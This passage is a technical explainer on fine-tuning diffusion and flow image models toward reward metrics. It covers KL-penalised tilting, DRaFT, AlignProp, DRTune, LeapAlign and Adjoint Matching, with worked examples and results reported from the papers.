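This is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1/3. For other values of β, the mean is 3/(1 + β) and the variance is β/(1 + β). The table gives KL in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| β | Mean | Variance | Average score | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | −2.33 | 0.54 |
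| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 2.22 |
| 0.1 | 2.73 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 4.46 |
| 0 (pure maximisation) | 3 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The first 2.2 nats raise the average score by 4.3 points, and the next 2.2 raise it by only 0.6. Pure maximisation gains the last 0.08 by producing the number 3 every time. The tilt itself narrows the distribution somewhat. A normal distribution with mean 2 and the original variance of 1 would have a smaller KL of 2 nats, but its average score would be −1, so at β = 0.5 it is worse overall (−2 against −1.77).

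Nobody can compute the KL term exactly for a real generator, because that requires the probability of each finished output. *Noise Hypernetworks* explains that for fast one-step generators this involves determinants too large to compute. Training usually penalises the squared difference between the customised and original velocities at noisy states instead. Passaro and colleagues note that, with suitable weights over time, this penalty equals the KL between whole sampling paths, which is an upper bound on the KL between finished outputs. It therefore also penalises changes along the path that don't affect the finished pictures. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that reaching the exact tilt also depends on how much noise the sampler adds during training.

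### How far a metric can reach

Many concepts are either present in an output or absent. Let p be the probability that the base model shows the concept, and suppose that outputs with the concept score Δ higher than outputs without it. The tilt multiplies the odds by exp(Δ/β), so reaching a probability q requires

Δ = β ln[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

To make the concept appear in 90% of outputs, the gap must be 6.8β if the base model shows it once in a hundred outputs, and 16.0β if it shows it once in a million. The resulting distributions have KL divergences from the base model of about 3.8 and 12.1 nats. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other distribution that shows the concept equally often has a smaller KL divergence from the base model.

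These score gaps are modest for such rare events. Sampling from the base model and keeping only the good outputs would take about a hundred attempts per success in the first case and a million in the second, and Uehara and colleagues recommend this method only when good outputs are already common. The score gap grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so it only a little more than doubles from the first case to the second.

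But many metrics have a limited range. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, and the one-in-a-million concept needs a β of about 0.06 or less. With a penalty that weak, incidental differences in score are amplified too: a difference of 0.1, perhaps from a background that happens to score higher, multiplies the odds by about 5.

If the metric gives the same score to every output that shows the concept, the tilt preserves their relative probabilities. In the one-in-a-hundred case, each of these outputs becomes 90 times as likely. If the base model's watercolours are mostly landscapes, the tilted model would produce watercolours far more often, and they would still be mostly landscapes.

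A tilt cannot create outputs that the base model never produces, because zero times any finite factor is zero. If the base in the one-dimensional example were uniform between −2 and 2 instead of normal, the outputs would crowd together just below 2 as β shrinks, but none would pass 2 to get closer to 3. Shin and colleagues prove that a deterministic sampler can produce the tilted distribution exactly by changing how often each starting noise occurs, with the generator frozen. Every image in the tilted distribution is therefore one that the base model already generates from some starting noise.

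In practice it is hard to tell whether a model never produces an output or almost never does. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, but many correct answers are too unlikely to find in any realistic number of attempts. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 1 in 2,700.

Their measurements on language models trained with right-or-wrong scores mostly show improvement on questions the base model could already solve given enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, the model ProRL succeeded 96% of the time at the first attempt and its base model 12%, which corresponds to a gap of about 5.2β. With 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved every question. Across all the benchmarks, one version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model had failed in a thousand or more attempts, but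 it failed 175 that the base model had solved. An exact tilt would make every correct answer at least as likely as before, so the losses presumably come from the training procedure rather than the goal.

The usefulness of a strong penalty therefore depends on how good the base model is. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* finds that a KL penalty preserves variety and helps generalisation when the base model is capable, but can limit learning when the model is weak.

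### Going beyond the base model's range

Methods that only maximise the score don't have this limit. Uehara and colleagues explain that backpropagating a reward works without a penalty, so it is suitable for finding high scores outside the training data. The metric's gradient gives a direction for training even where the base model has no outputs. If the base model's outputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the slope of the score at x = 2 is still 1, so training can change the weights until the outputs pass 2 and reach 3.

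The metric may be wrong there. The number 3 is a good answer only if −(x − 3)²/2 still measures something useful at 3, and a neural network's score isn't guaranteed to be useful outside its training data. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues warn that neural reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that score well for the wrong reasons, and that these lead to unwanted artefacts.

One can also update the base model in stages. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* observes that steering a fixed model can raise the objective only so far, because the pretrained network keeps pulling the outputs back. Its method steers the model, refits the network on a mixture of the original data and the new outputs, and repeats. A simplified version for the one-dimensional example would use each tilted distribution as the next base. With the normal base and β = 0.5, the means would be 2, 2.4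 and about 2.57, approaching 3. Two rounds at β = 0.5 give the same result as one at β = 0.25, so exact repeated tilting weakens the penalty, but outputs with zero probability under the original base still have zero probability. To produce those outputs, the refitted network has to generalise beyond its examples.

In *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data*, De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) try to widen the base model's range before anyone searches it for high scores. They use a verifier, a function that returns 1 for designs it accepts and 0 for designs it rejects. A strong verifier accepts all valid designs and no others. Such verifiers are rare in science, so the practical method assumes a weak one, which rejects some invalid designs but accepts others. For example, a check on the distances between atoms can rule out some impossible molecules, but passing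 it doesn't prove that a molecule is possible.

With a strong verifier, the goal is the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, among those that produce only accepted designs. The answer is an even spread over all valid designs, whatever the base model was. With a weak verifier, this would also spread outputs over all the invalid designs that the verifier misses, so the objective keeps a KL penalty:

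maximise entropy(p_new) − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_base), using accepted designs only

Solving this as before gives p_new(x) ∝ p_base(x)^(β/(1+β)) on the accepted designs, which is a flattened copy of the base distribution. If β = 1/9, the exponent is 0.1, and a region that was a million times less dense than another becomes only about four times less dense. If β = 9, the exponent is 0.9, and the ratio falls only to about 250,000. This version therefore makes the base model's rarest accepted designs more common, but regions where the base density is exactly zero stay empty.

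The Flow Expander algorithm alternates between two fine-tuning steps. The expansion step pushes noisy states away from regions where the model's density is already high, using the gradient of the log-density, which can be computed from the network's predictions. The projection step fine-tunes on the logarithm of the verifier's output, so that designs the verifier rejects lose their probability.

De Santi and colleagues tested the weak-verifier version on a model of small molecules. The verifier rejected any molecule with two atoms closer than 0.975 ångströms, and the diversity score behaved roughly like a count of distinct shapes. Five rounds raised diversity from 89 to 100. An earlier method that explores without a verifier reached 103, but only 69% of its molecules were valid, against 81% for Flow Expander. On larger, drug-like molecules, three rounds raised diversity from 476 to 529 and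 validity from 72% to 82%. The validity test included the same distance check as the verifier, which probably explains part of the gain in validity. Both experiments measured only diversity and validity, so they don't show whether a later search for a useful property would find better molecules.

### Combining several metrics

Users often care about more than one property, and the usual method is to add up the metrics with weights:

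r(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + …

In the tilted distribution, the exponential of the weighted sum of metrics is a product of factors exp(w₁r₁(x)/β), exp(w₂r₂(x)/β) and so on. Each metric therefore tilts the base model with its own effective β, which is β divided by the metric's weight.

The weights set how much a gain on one metric counts relative to a gain on another. Clark and colleagues weighted PickScore by 10, HPSv2 by 2 and the LAION predictor by 0.05, so a one-point gain from the LAION predictor counted as much as a gain of 0.025 on HPSv2 or 0.005 on PickScore. The gradients behind these weights probably differ in size largely because the metrics use different units. The LAION scale runs from 1 to 10, whereas the other two metrics build on a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. With equal weights, the metric with the largest gradient would dominate every update. PickScore's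 weight, 200 times that of the LAION predictor, therefore doesn't mean that anyone considered PickScore 200 times as important.

Dividing each score by its typical spread removes the units. Passaro and colleagues divide their main score by its standard deviation over a group of outputs for the same prompt, then add a second term. The overall size of the weights also matters once there is a penalty, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving β. Clark and colleagues maximised the sum without a penalty, so only the ratios between the weights affected which outputs were best.

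A weighted sum lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. The combined model of Clark and colleagues sometimes produced detailed images even when the prompt specified a simple style. They also trained one LoRA on PickScore and another on HPSv2, then added the two sets of weights in different proportions, which let them adjust the balance and control the style without further training. The mixed models' images were both more saturated and more detailed than the base model's.

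Some requirements shouldn't be traded off against others. De Santi and colleagues combine weak verifiers, such as separate checks of a molecule's bonds, its graph of connections and its three-dimensional shape, by accepting only designs that pass every one. This avoids having to decide how much of one property makes up for a lack of another, and each additional check can only narrow the accepted set.

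A metric on a whole set of outputs, such as a Fréchet distance, can also be added to the sum, but its contribution changes during training. Suppose the average brightness m of all outputs should be 0.5, and the set metric is −(m − 0.5)². Producing slightly more of picture x changes this metric in proportion to −2(m − 0.5) times the brightness of x. When m is 0.42, this change is positive and larger for brighter pictures. It is zero when m is 0.5 and negative when m is above 0.5.

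Passaro and colleagues show that the tilted formula still holds with this bonus added to the ordinary score. Because the bonus depends on the final distribution, the result can't be calculated directly, so their method re-estimates the bonus from the current model's outputs during training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, adding a set-level term to the usual penalty increased diversity by up to 29% at the same reward.

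## Passing the gradient back through the sampling steps

Training on a metric's gradient means backpropagating the gradient of the score from the final output to the model's weights. The model uses these weights at every sampling step, so a small change to one of them slightly changes the result of the first step, which changes the input to the second step, and so on through to the final output.

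Write one sampling step as x_{t−1} = step(x_t, θ), where t counts the steps left, from T down to 1. If a state consists of N numbers, the slopes of the step's output with respect to its input fill a table of N rows and N columns, called the Jacobian, J_t = ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t. The chain rule then gives

∂r/∂θ = Σ_t (∂r/∂x_0) · J_1 · J_2 ⋯ J_{t−1} · (∂x_{t−1}/∂θ)

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights in step t, with that step's input held fixed. The Jacobians carry this effect through all later steps. With 50 steps, the term for the final step (t = 1) has no Jacobians, and the term for the first step has 49.

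### Growth and memory

Suppose sampling takes 50 steps, each state is a single number, each step computes x_{t−1} = 1.2·x_t + w, and the score is x_0. Raising w slightly at the final step raises the score by the same amount. At the first step, the change passes through 49 more steps and grows by a factor of 1.2^49, or about 7,600. A change to the starting noise grows by a factor of 1.2^50, or about 9,100. The gradient of the score with respect to w is the sum of the contributions from all 50 steps, about 45,500. The first ten steps contribute 84% of this total, and the last ten contribute less than 0.1%.

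This is the exploding gradient problem, which researchers first encountered in recurrent networks, where one network also runs many times on its own output. The gradient is correct but hard to use, because two similar pictures can produce updates of very different sizes. If the growth per step were 1.25 instead of 1.2, the factor over 50 steps would be about 70,000. With a factor of 0.8 per step, the first step's contribution would shrink to about 0.00002, and training would barely change the model's behaviour in the early steps.

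Memory is the other difficulty, because backpropagation needs the intermediate values from all the steps. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 gigabytes. A chain of 50 steps would therefore need about 1 terabyte, which is more than the combined memory of twelve 80-gigabyte processors. Training a LoRA instead of the full network reduces this to about 500 gigabytes, which is still far too much.

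### Recomputing instead of storing

Gradient checkpointing, an older technique for training deep networks, solves the memory problem exactly. Clark and colleagues apply it with one checkpoint per sampling step:

1. Run the sampler to the end, keeping each step's input x_t and discarding everything that the network computed inside the step.
2. Score the output and compute ∂r/∂x_0.
3. Take the stored input of the final step, run the network on it again, and this time keep the intermediate values. Backpropagate through this one step to get its contribution to the weight gradient, as well as ∂r/∂x_1.
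4. Discard the intermediate values and do the same for the step before, until the sweep reaches the starting noise.

The stored inputs are small. Stable Diffusion's compressed code for a 512 by 512 picture has 16,384 numbers, so 50 such codes take up about 3 megabytes. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that checkpointing reduced memory use from 512 gigabytes to 15, while the extra network runs roughly doubled the computation per training step. They also tried a reversible sampler, EDICT, which needs no stored inputs because its steps can be reversed exactly. It was about half as fast as checkpointing and ended with a lower average score, 2.95 against 3.30.

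### Solving a second equation backwards

Pan and colleagues avoid storing even the inputs. Their method, AdjointDPM, treats the sampler as a solver for a differential equation, which gives the rate at which the state changes at each time t:

dx/dt = s(x, t, θ)

Sampling follows this equation from t = T, the noise, to t = 0, the picture. Now let a(t) = ∂L/∂x_t, the slope of the loss with respect to the state at time t. This quantity, called the adjoint, follows an equation of its own:

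da/dt = −aᵀ · ∂s/∂x

This is the chain rule for infinitely small steps. The value of a at t = 0 is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which the metric supplies. A solver starts there and follows the equation back to t = T, where a is the slope with respect to the starting noise. On the way it adds up the gradient for the weights:

∂L/∂θ = −∫ aᵀ · (∂s/∂θ) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

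The adjoint equation depends on the state x_t at each moment, so the solver reconstructs x_t by running the sampling equation in reverse alongside the adjoint equation. Memory use therefore stays constant regardless of the number of sampling steps. The same procedure gives gradients with respect to the prompt's conditioning.

The gradient still grows, however. If s = −k·x, the finished output is e^(kT) times the starting noise, and the adjoint grows from 1 to e^(kT) on the way back, which is the same factor of about 9,100 when kT = 9.12. The gradient is also only as accurate as the solver, because the reconstructed path can drift from the original. Checkpointing doesn't have this problem, since it returns to the stored states.

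To reduce the solver's errors, Pan and colleagues change variables. For a diffusion model the sampling equation is

dx/dt = f(t)·x + (g(t)²/(2σ_t)) · ε̂(x, t)

where f and g come from the noise schedule and ε̂ is the predicted noise. The first term only rescales the state and has an exact solution, but a general-purpose solver approximates it along with the rest. The two terms can also change at very different speeds, which makes the equation "stiff" and forces the solver to take small steps. The new variables remove the first term. For the standard schedule, ignoring the trace of noise left at t = 0, they are

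y = x_t/α_t and ρ = σ_t/α_t, which gives dy/dρ = ε̂

This works because dividing the mixing formula x_t = α_t·x_0 + σ_t·ε by α_t gives y = x_0 + ρ·ε, so y changes with ρ at a rate equal to the noise. The solver therefore has to approximate only the network's contribution. The adjoint equation simplifies in the same way.

Pan and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. With 10 network evaluations per picture, solving the original equation gave an FID of 9.50 and solving the new one gave 4.36 (lower is better). With 50 evaluations, the figures were 5.64 and 2.58. DPM-Solver, a specialised fast sampler, did about as well as the new equation, with an FID of 4.70 at 10 evaluations and 2.62 at 50. This check didn't measure the accuracy of the gradients.

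Their experiment with a painting style gives indirect evidence that the gradients are good enough to train on. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion against one reference picture, using 100 generated images from ten prompts. On all five prompts they list, the results matched the prompt better, by CLIP score, than those of DreamBooth and Textual Inversion. For "airplane", their method scored 27.34, compared with 21.98 for DreamBooth and 24.44 for Textual Inversion. But this score measures whether the airplane is still recognisable and is a poor measure of style. The loss also included a term that kept the content close to the original model's images.

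### Four methods in one loop

Checkpointing and the adjoint method are meant to compute the whole gradient, but most later methods compute only part of it. They use the stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant, so backpropagation stops there. Below, sg(x) stands for x with a stop-gradient.

Clark and colleagues' basic method, DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), backpropagates through all the sampling steps, with checkpointing and a LoRA. DRaFT-K backpropagates only through the last K steps. DRaFT-LV ("low variance") trains only the last step, but on several noisy versions of the same picture. An earlier method, ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), scores a one-step estimate instead of a finished picture. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced both ReFL and the ImageReward preference model.

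Clark and colleagues show that all four are versions of one loop:

1. Draw a prompt c and starting noise x_T, and choose a cut-off step t_cut.
2. For t = T, …, 1:
   - If t = t_cut, replace x_t with sg(x_t).
   - Compute the one-step estimate x̂_0 from x_t.
   - In ReFL only, if t = t_cut, take x̂_0 as the output and leave the loop.
   - Otherwise mix x̂_0 with slightly less noise to get x_{t−1}.
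3. Compute the gradient of r(x_0, c) with respect to the weights.
4. In DRaFT-LV only, add a little fresh noise to the finished picture, x_1 = α_1·sg(x_0) + σ_1·ε, remove it with one call to the network, score the result and add its gradient to the total. Repeat this n times.
5. Move the weights a little along the gradient.

| Method | Cut-off step | What the metric scores | Steps that contribute to the gradient |
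|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | T | Finished picture | All |
| DRaFT-K | K | Finished picture | The last K |
| DRaFT-LV | 1 | Finished picture and n re-noised copies | The last one, n + 1 times |
| ReFL | Random, from 1 to m | One-step estimate | One late step |

ReFL's cut-off has to be late because early one-step estimates are blurry. Xu and colleagues scored such estimates with ImageReward over 40 sampling steps. During the first 15 steps, every picture scored low. Good pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but their final quality was clear only after about step 30. ReFL therefore picks a random step between 30 and 40. To prevent overfitting, the original version also keeps training on captioned images with the ordinary loss, so it still needs a dataset. In *LeapAlign*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) left this loss out when they adapted ReFL to a newer model, because a running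 average of the weights was enough.

The re-noised copies in DRaFT-LV add little compute because most of each update goes into generating the image. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass through a network takes about as much compute as two forward passes. A 50-step DRaFT update therefore takes the equivalent of about 200 forward passes, counting recomputation, and a DRaFT-1 update takes about 52. Two re-noised copies add about 6. Clark and colleagues report an overhead of around 10%, in line with this estimate, and learning about twice as fast as with DRaFT-1.

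### Shorter gradients gave better results

One would expect the full gradient to teach the model more per update and the truncated one to be merely cheaper. Clark and colleagues found that truncation also improved learning per update. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, one of the human preference models, for 10,000 updates with each method, sampling in 50 steps:

| Method | Average HPSv2 score |
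|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 (all steps) | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

Training on the LAION aesthetic predictor gave similar results, which got worse once K passed 10. K = 5 scored slightly higher than K = 1 on HPSv2, but K = 1 gave the most improvement per unit of computation.

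The likely cause is the growth described above. Clark and colleagues measured the gradient and found that its size explodes as K increases. The standard remedy is clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever its size exceeds a limit. A very tight limit of 0.001 helped DRaFT-50 substantially, and a loose limit of 1,000 impeded it. DRaFT-1 trained about equally well with any limit, and clipping didn't close the gap between DRaFT-50 and DRaFT-1.

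Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, and the direction seems to be part of the problem. In the one-number example, the first ten steps would still contribute 84% of the clipped gradient's size. For the real model, Clark and colleagues compared the directions of the one-step gradient and longer ones. Beyond K = 30 the two were nearly at right angles, so an update along the longer gradient makes almost no progress in the direction that works well for DRaFT-1.

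Xu and colleagues report that training only the last step was very unstable and gave bad images, which is why ReFL varies the step. But Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT-1, which in their framework is the same as ReFL with m = 1, slightly outscored their ReFL. The results may differ because Clark and colleagues trained only a LoRA, with weight decay that pulled it back towards the base model.

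Prabhudesai and colleagues also got better results by backpropagating through more steps. Their method, AlignProp, backpropagates through a random number of steps, drawn uniformly from 0 to 50 for each update. This avoids a fixed bias towards late steps and prevented the collapse to a single image that full backpropagation caused within two passes through the prompts. After 100 passes on HPSv2, random lengths scored 3.30 on their scale, K = 10 scored 3.14 and K = 1 scored 2.91. People preferred AlignProp's image quality to ReFL's in 71% of 500 answers. *Text2Stereo* (2025) later used AlignProp to make the two images in a stereo pair consistent.

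These comparisons count passes through the prompts, which favours methods that do more work in each pass. In *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) instead gave every method two hours on four A100 GPUs. On version 2.1 of the same preference model, AlignProp scored lowest at 34.04, compared with 37.62 for DRaFT-10 and 39.02 for DRaFT-LV.

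### How training the last step changes the whole picture

DRaFT-1 and DRaFT-LV change the colours, lighting and style of the pictures a model produces, even though they take gradients only from the last of 50 sampling steps. By then the picture is almost finished, and that step alone can change only fine detail.

This happens because the same network, with the same LoRA, runs at all 50 steps and receives the noise level as an input. A change learned at the last step, where the noise level is lowest, therefore carries over to the others. If the network has learned to make its estimate of a nearly finished house slightly brighter, it will probably do the same at the step before. Each brighter state becomes the input for the next step, so the small changes add up to a visible one.

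Clark and colleagues tested which sampling steps matter by switching the LoRA on partway through sampling. When it was active for only the last few steps, the pictures hardly changed, even though it had been trained on those steps. It had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference. They also ran the reverse experiment, using the LoRA at the start and then switching it off, and found that the early steps matter as well.

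This carry-over has limits. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their LoRA for ten steps at a time and found that the early steps mostly affected what the picture showed, and the late steps its fine detail. A gradient from the last step can train the network to finish a picture, but it carries little information about how to arrange one, because the arrangement is already fixed by then.

Wu and colleagues found a metric that exposes this limit. To teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make mirror-symmetric pictures, they minimised

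‖x − flip(x)‖ / std(x)

where flip mirrors the picture, the bars add up the absolute differences between pixels, and std is the standard deviation of the pixel values. Dividing by it prevents the model from getting a good score with a blank picture. They added a CLIP score to keep the pictures faithful to the prompt. After two hours of training, ReFL, DRaFT-10, DRaFT-LV and AlignProp all ended between 0.73 and 0.78, and their pictures were not symmetric. AlignProp does train early steps, but slowly. The method that Wu and colleagues propose, DRTune, reached 0.055.

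### Reaching the early steps

DRTune puts the stop-gradient in a different place. A sampling step adds a rescaled copy of its input to the network's prediction:

x_{t−1} = a_t·x_t + b_t·ε_θ(x_t, t) + c_t·ε

The numbers a_t, b_t and c_t depend on the sampler, and ε is any fresh noise it adds. The input x_t affects the output both directly and through the network. DRTune blocks the gradient through the network by replacing ε_θ(x_t, t) with ε_θ(sg(x_t), t). The Jacobian of each step is then the number a_t, so the gradient reaches an early step after a few multiplications, without backpropagating through the steps in between.

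In the one-number example, each step can be written as x_{t−1} = x_t + (0.2·x_t + w), with the network's part in brackets. If the network's input is held constant, each step contributes exactly 1 to the gradient with respect to w, so the total is 50 instead of 45,500. Early and late steps then count equally, but the gradient ignores how a change at one step alters the network's predictions at later ones.

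Because the steps no longer depend on each other in the backward pass, DRTune can train any subset of them. Wu and colleagues choose evenly spaced steps from a random starting point, and find that training about a tenth of the steps works best. Without the stop-gradient, the gradient grew rapidly once K reached about 15, and full DRaFT failed to learn. Adding the stop-gradient let full DRaFT learn, and AlignProp reached a similar score in about half as many iterations. DRTune scored best on all seven metrics tested, but outside the symmetry task some margins were tiny, such as 0.2492 against 0.2491 on PickScore.

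Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, arrive at a similar shortcut from research on running all the sampling steps in parallel. That research writes the finished output as the starting noise minus the sum of all the steps' changes:

x_0 = x_T − (1/N) · Σ_t u_θ(x_t, t)

where N is the number of steps and u_θ is the velocity. Each step appears in this sum directly, so the metric's gradient can go straight to one step and skip the rest. Dou and colleagues backpropagate through only that step, which reduces computation by about 90% compared with full backpropagation, often with better results. Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, also ignore the Jacobians and need no backward pass through the sampler at all.

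*LeapAlign* restores part of what these shortcuts leave out. It is designed for flow models, in which a single call to the network can jump from any time k to any earlier time j on the way to the picture. Each update first runs the full sampler, with 25 steps, and picks two random times k > j from the path. It then replaces the path with two leaps:

x̂_j = x_k − (k − j)·v_θ(x_k)
x̂_0 = x_j − j·v_θ(x_j)

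A leap lands near the state that the full sampler reached, but not exactly on it. Liang and colleagues correct this with a stop-gradient, replacing x̂_j with x̂_j + sg(x_j − x̂_j). The value of this expression is the true state x_j, while its slope is that of the leap. They treat x_0 in the same way, so the metric scores the properly sampled picture and the gradient passes through only two calls to the network. The gradient of the picture with respect to the weights has three terms:

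∂x_0/∂θ = −j·∂v_θ(x_j)/∂θ − (k − j)·∂v_θ(x_k)/∂θ + j(k − j)·(∂v_θ(x_j)/∂x_j)·(∂v_θ(x_k)/∂θ)

The first two terms are the weights' direct effects on the two leaps, and DRTune keeps these terms too. The third, nested term describes how a change in the first leap alters the network's prediction in the second. If k = 0.8 and j = 0.3, the direct terms have coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5 and the nested term has a coefficient of 0.15, but the Jacobian inside the nested term can make it much larger than the others. Liang and colleagues multiply the nested term by 0.3. They also give more weight to updates in which the leaps land close to the true path, because a gradient taken along a very different path can be misleading.

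The flow model FLUX.1-dev was trained with HPSv2.1 as the metric and tested on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The base model scored 0.654. Training with DRTune raised the score to 0.710 and LeapAlign raised it to 0.742, while the best reinforcement learning method in the comparison reached 0.723. LeapAlign also raised the share of pictures with correct relative positions from 19.5% to 30.3%, and the share with each colour on the right object from 45% to 66%. Choosing LeapAlign's two times from the whole path worked better than choosing them only from the second half, which supports the view that layout depends on the early steps.

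Reaching those steps helped less than one would expect from the symmetry experiment. ReFL, which trains only late steps, averaged about 0.701 on the six GenEval tasks, almost as much as DRTune. Liang and colleagues had to write their own versions of DRTune and DRaFT-LV because neither had official code, so small differences between methods may be due to the implementations.

The nested term also explains little of LeapAlign's advantage over DRTune. On the training metric, LeapAlign scored 0.4092 with the nested term and 0.4064 without it, while DRTune scored 0.3882, so about seven-eighths of the gap comes from other parts of the method. At full strength, the term made the gradients larger and training harder. A third leap used more memory and brought no improvement.

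## Training toward targets shifted by the metric's gradient

DRTune and LeapAlign shorten the route by which the metric's gradient reaches the weights, but the gradient still has to pass back through part of the sampling. Another family of methods uses the gradient to work out, for each noisy state, which velocity the customised model should predict there. It then trains the network to predict that velocity:

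target velocity = base velocity − shift

The shift points in the direction that raises the metric. The target is the base velocity minus this shift, because the sampler follows a flow model's velocity backwards, from t = 1 to t = 0. If the base velocity for one pixel is 0.30 and the shift is 0.02, the target is 0.28. With the same shift at every step, the pixel would end up 0.02 brighter, plus any change from the network's response to the brighter states.

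The target is a fixed list of numbers, like the true noise in pretraining, so each training example needs a backward pass through only one call to the customised network, however many steps the sampler takes. The methods differ in how they compute the shift, which affects how much computation training takes and the distribution the customised model ends up with.

### How the starting noise gets in the way

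A penalty on the whole sampling path, the usual substitute for the KL between finished outputs, can change the answer, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show. The starting noise comes from the same distribution before and after training, so training can change only what happens after each draw. The best solution tilts the outputs of each starting noise separately:

p_new(x_0 | x_T) = p_base(x_0 | x_T) · exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_T)

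The tilted distribution has a single Z for all outputs, but here each starting noise x_T has its own Z(x_T), the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) over the outputs the base model makes from it. A starting noise that usually leads to high-scoring pictures has a large Z(x_T), and dividing by it cancels part of the advantage those pictures get from their scores.

Suppose that there are only two starting noises, A and B, and that each comes up half the time. A bright house scores 1, a dark one scores 0, half of the base model's houses are bright, and β = 0.5. The tilted distribution would make 88% of the houses bright. What training achieves depends on how strongly the starting noise determines the result:

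| Bright houses from A, before training | Bright houses from B, before training | Bright houses overall, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 90% | 72% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows a deterministic sampler, which turns each starting noise into one picture. That leaves nothing to reweight, so training has no effect. Language models don't have this problem because they have no starting noise.

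To get the first row, the finished picture has to be independent of the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this by adding fresh noise during sampling, according to what they call the memoryless schedule. For a flow model with the straight-line mixture, its strength g(t) is given by

g(t)² = 2t/(1 − t)

This is infinite at t = 1, 18 at t = 0.9, 0.22 at t = 0.1 and zero for the finished picture. The added noise erases the influence of the starting point while the state is still mostly noise, then tapers off. Each step also removes more noise than usual to offset what the schedule adds.

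The fresh noise is needed only during training. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that this schedule is the only one that lets the user sample with any amount of noise after training, including none, and still get the tilted distribution. For diffusion models, the schedule amounts to the original sampler of Ho and colleagues in the limit of many small steps. Earlier work corrected the bias by learning a new distribution for the starting noise, which requires an additional model.

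### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues combine this schedule with a training method called Adjoint Matching. The adjoint a(t) is again the slope of the loss with respect to the noisy state x_t, and the loss is now −r(x_0)/β. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current model's sampler with the memoryless noise and store the path.
2. Compute the metric's gradient at the finished picture, which gives a(0) = −∇r(x_0)/β.
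3. Carry this gradient back along the stored path, through the base model's steps, to get a(t) at each noisy state.
4. Train the customised network towards the target v_base(x_t) + (g(t)²/2) · a(t) at those states.

Step 3 still requires a backward pass through the base network at every sampling step. But it computes gradients only with respect to the network's input, and it can discard each step's intermediate values before starting the next.

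Step 3 uses a simplified, "lean" adjoint. A small change to a noisy state affects the training objective in three ways: through the base model's later steps, through the customised model's later corrections, and through the penalty on those corrections. The lean adjoint keeps only the effect through the base model. At the optimum, the other two effects cancel on average, because a slightly larger correction would raise the score and the penalty equally. Earlier in training they don't cancel, so the lean adjoint is not the exact gradient of the objective. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimum is still the only point where the expected training loss is stationary. Omitting the other two effects also saves a backward pass through the customised network.

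The experiments tested the method on a flow model for 512 by 512 images, with ImageReward as the metric. HPSv2 was kept out of training and used to check whether gains were real. Each method had roughly the same training time, and sampling after training added no fresh noise. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Method | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 56.5 |
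| Full adjoint | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 (all steps) | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/β = 1,000 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/β = 12,500 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At the stronger setting, Adjoint Matching matched DRaFT-1's score and kept much more variety. It also did far better than the full adjoint, which has the same objective, so the lean adjoint seems to improve results as well as save compute. Adjoint Matching's lead over DRaFT-40 in score and variety is within the error bars, though its images fitted their prompts better by CLIP score (31.7 against 30.1). It is also more practical than DRaFT-1 because β sets the balance between score and variety, whereas DRaFT-1 users have to find that balance by stopping training at the right moment.

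### Removing the backward pass

Adjoint Matching is slow because sampling with so much fresh noise takes many small steps, and the gradient then has to be carried back through the base network at each step. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Shin, Shin and colleagues, 2026) removes both problems by changing the reference process, which is the process the penalty measures departures from. Adjoint Matching uses the base model's own sampler as the reference. The new reference only rescales the state and adds noise, so carrying the gradient back to time t means multiplying it by a known number.

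This simple process ends in a normal distribution, p_simple, and not in pictures. Tilting it by r alone would give the wrong result, so the method adds a correction to the metric:

r(x)/β + ln p_base(x) − ln p_simple(x)

Multiplying p_simple by the exponential of this expression gives p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which is the tilted distribution up to the constant Z. Training needs only the gradient of ln p_base, which the base network approximates.

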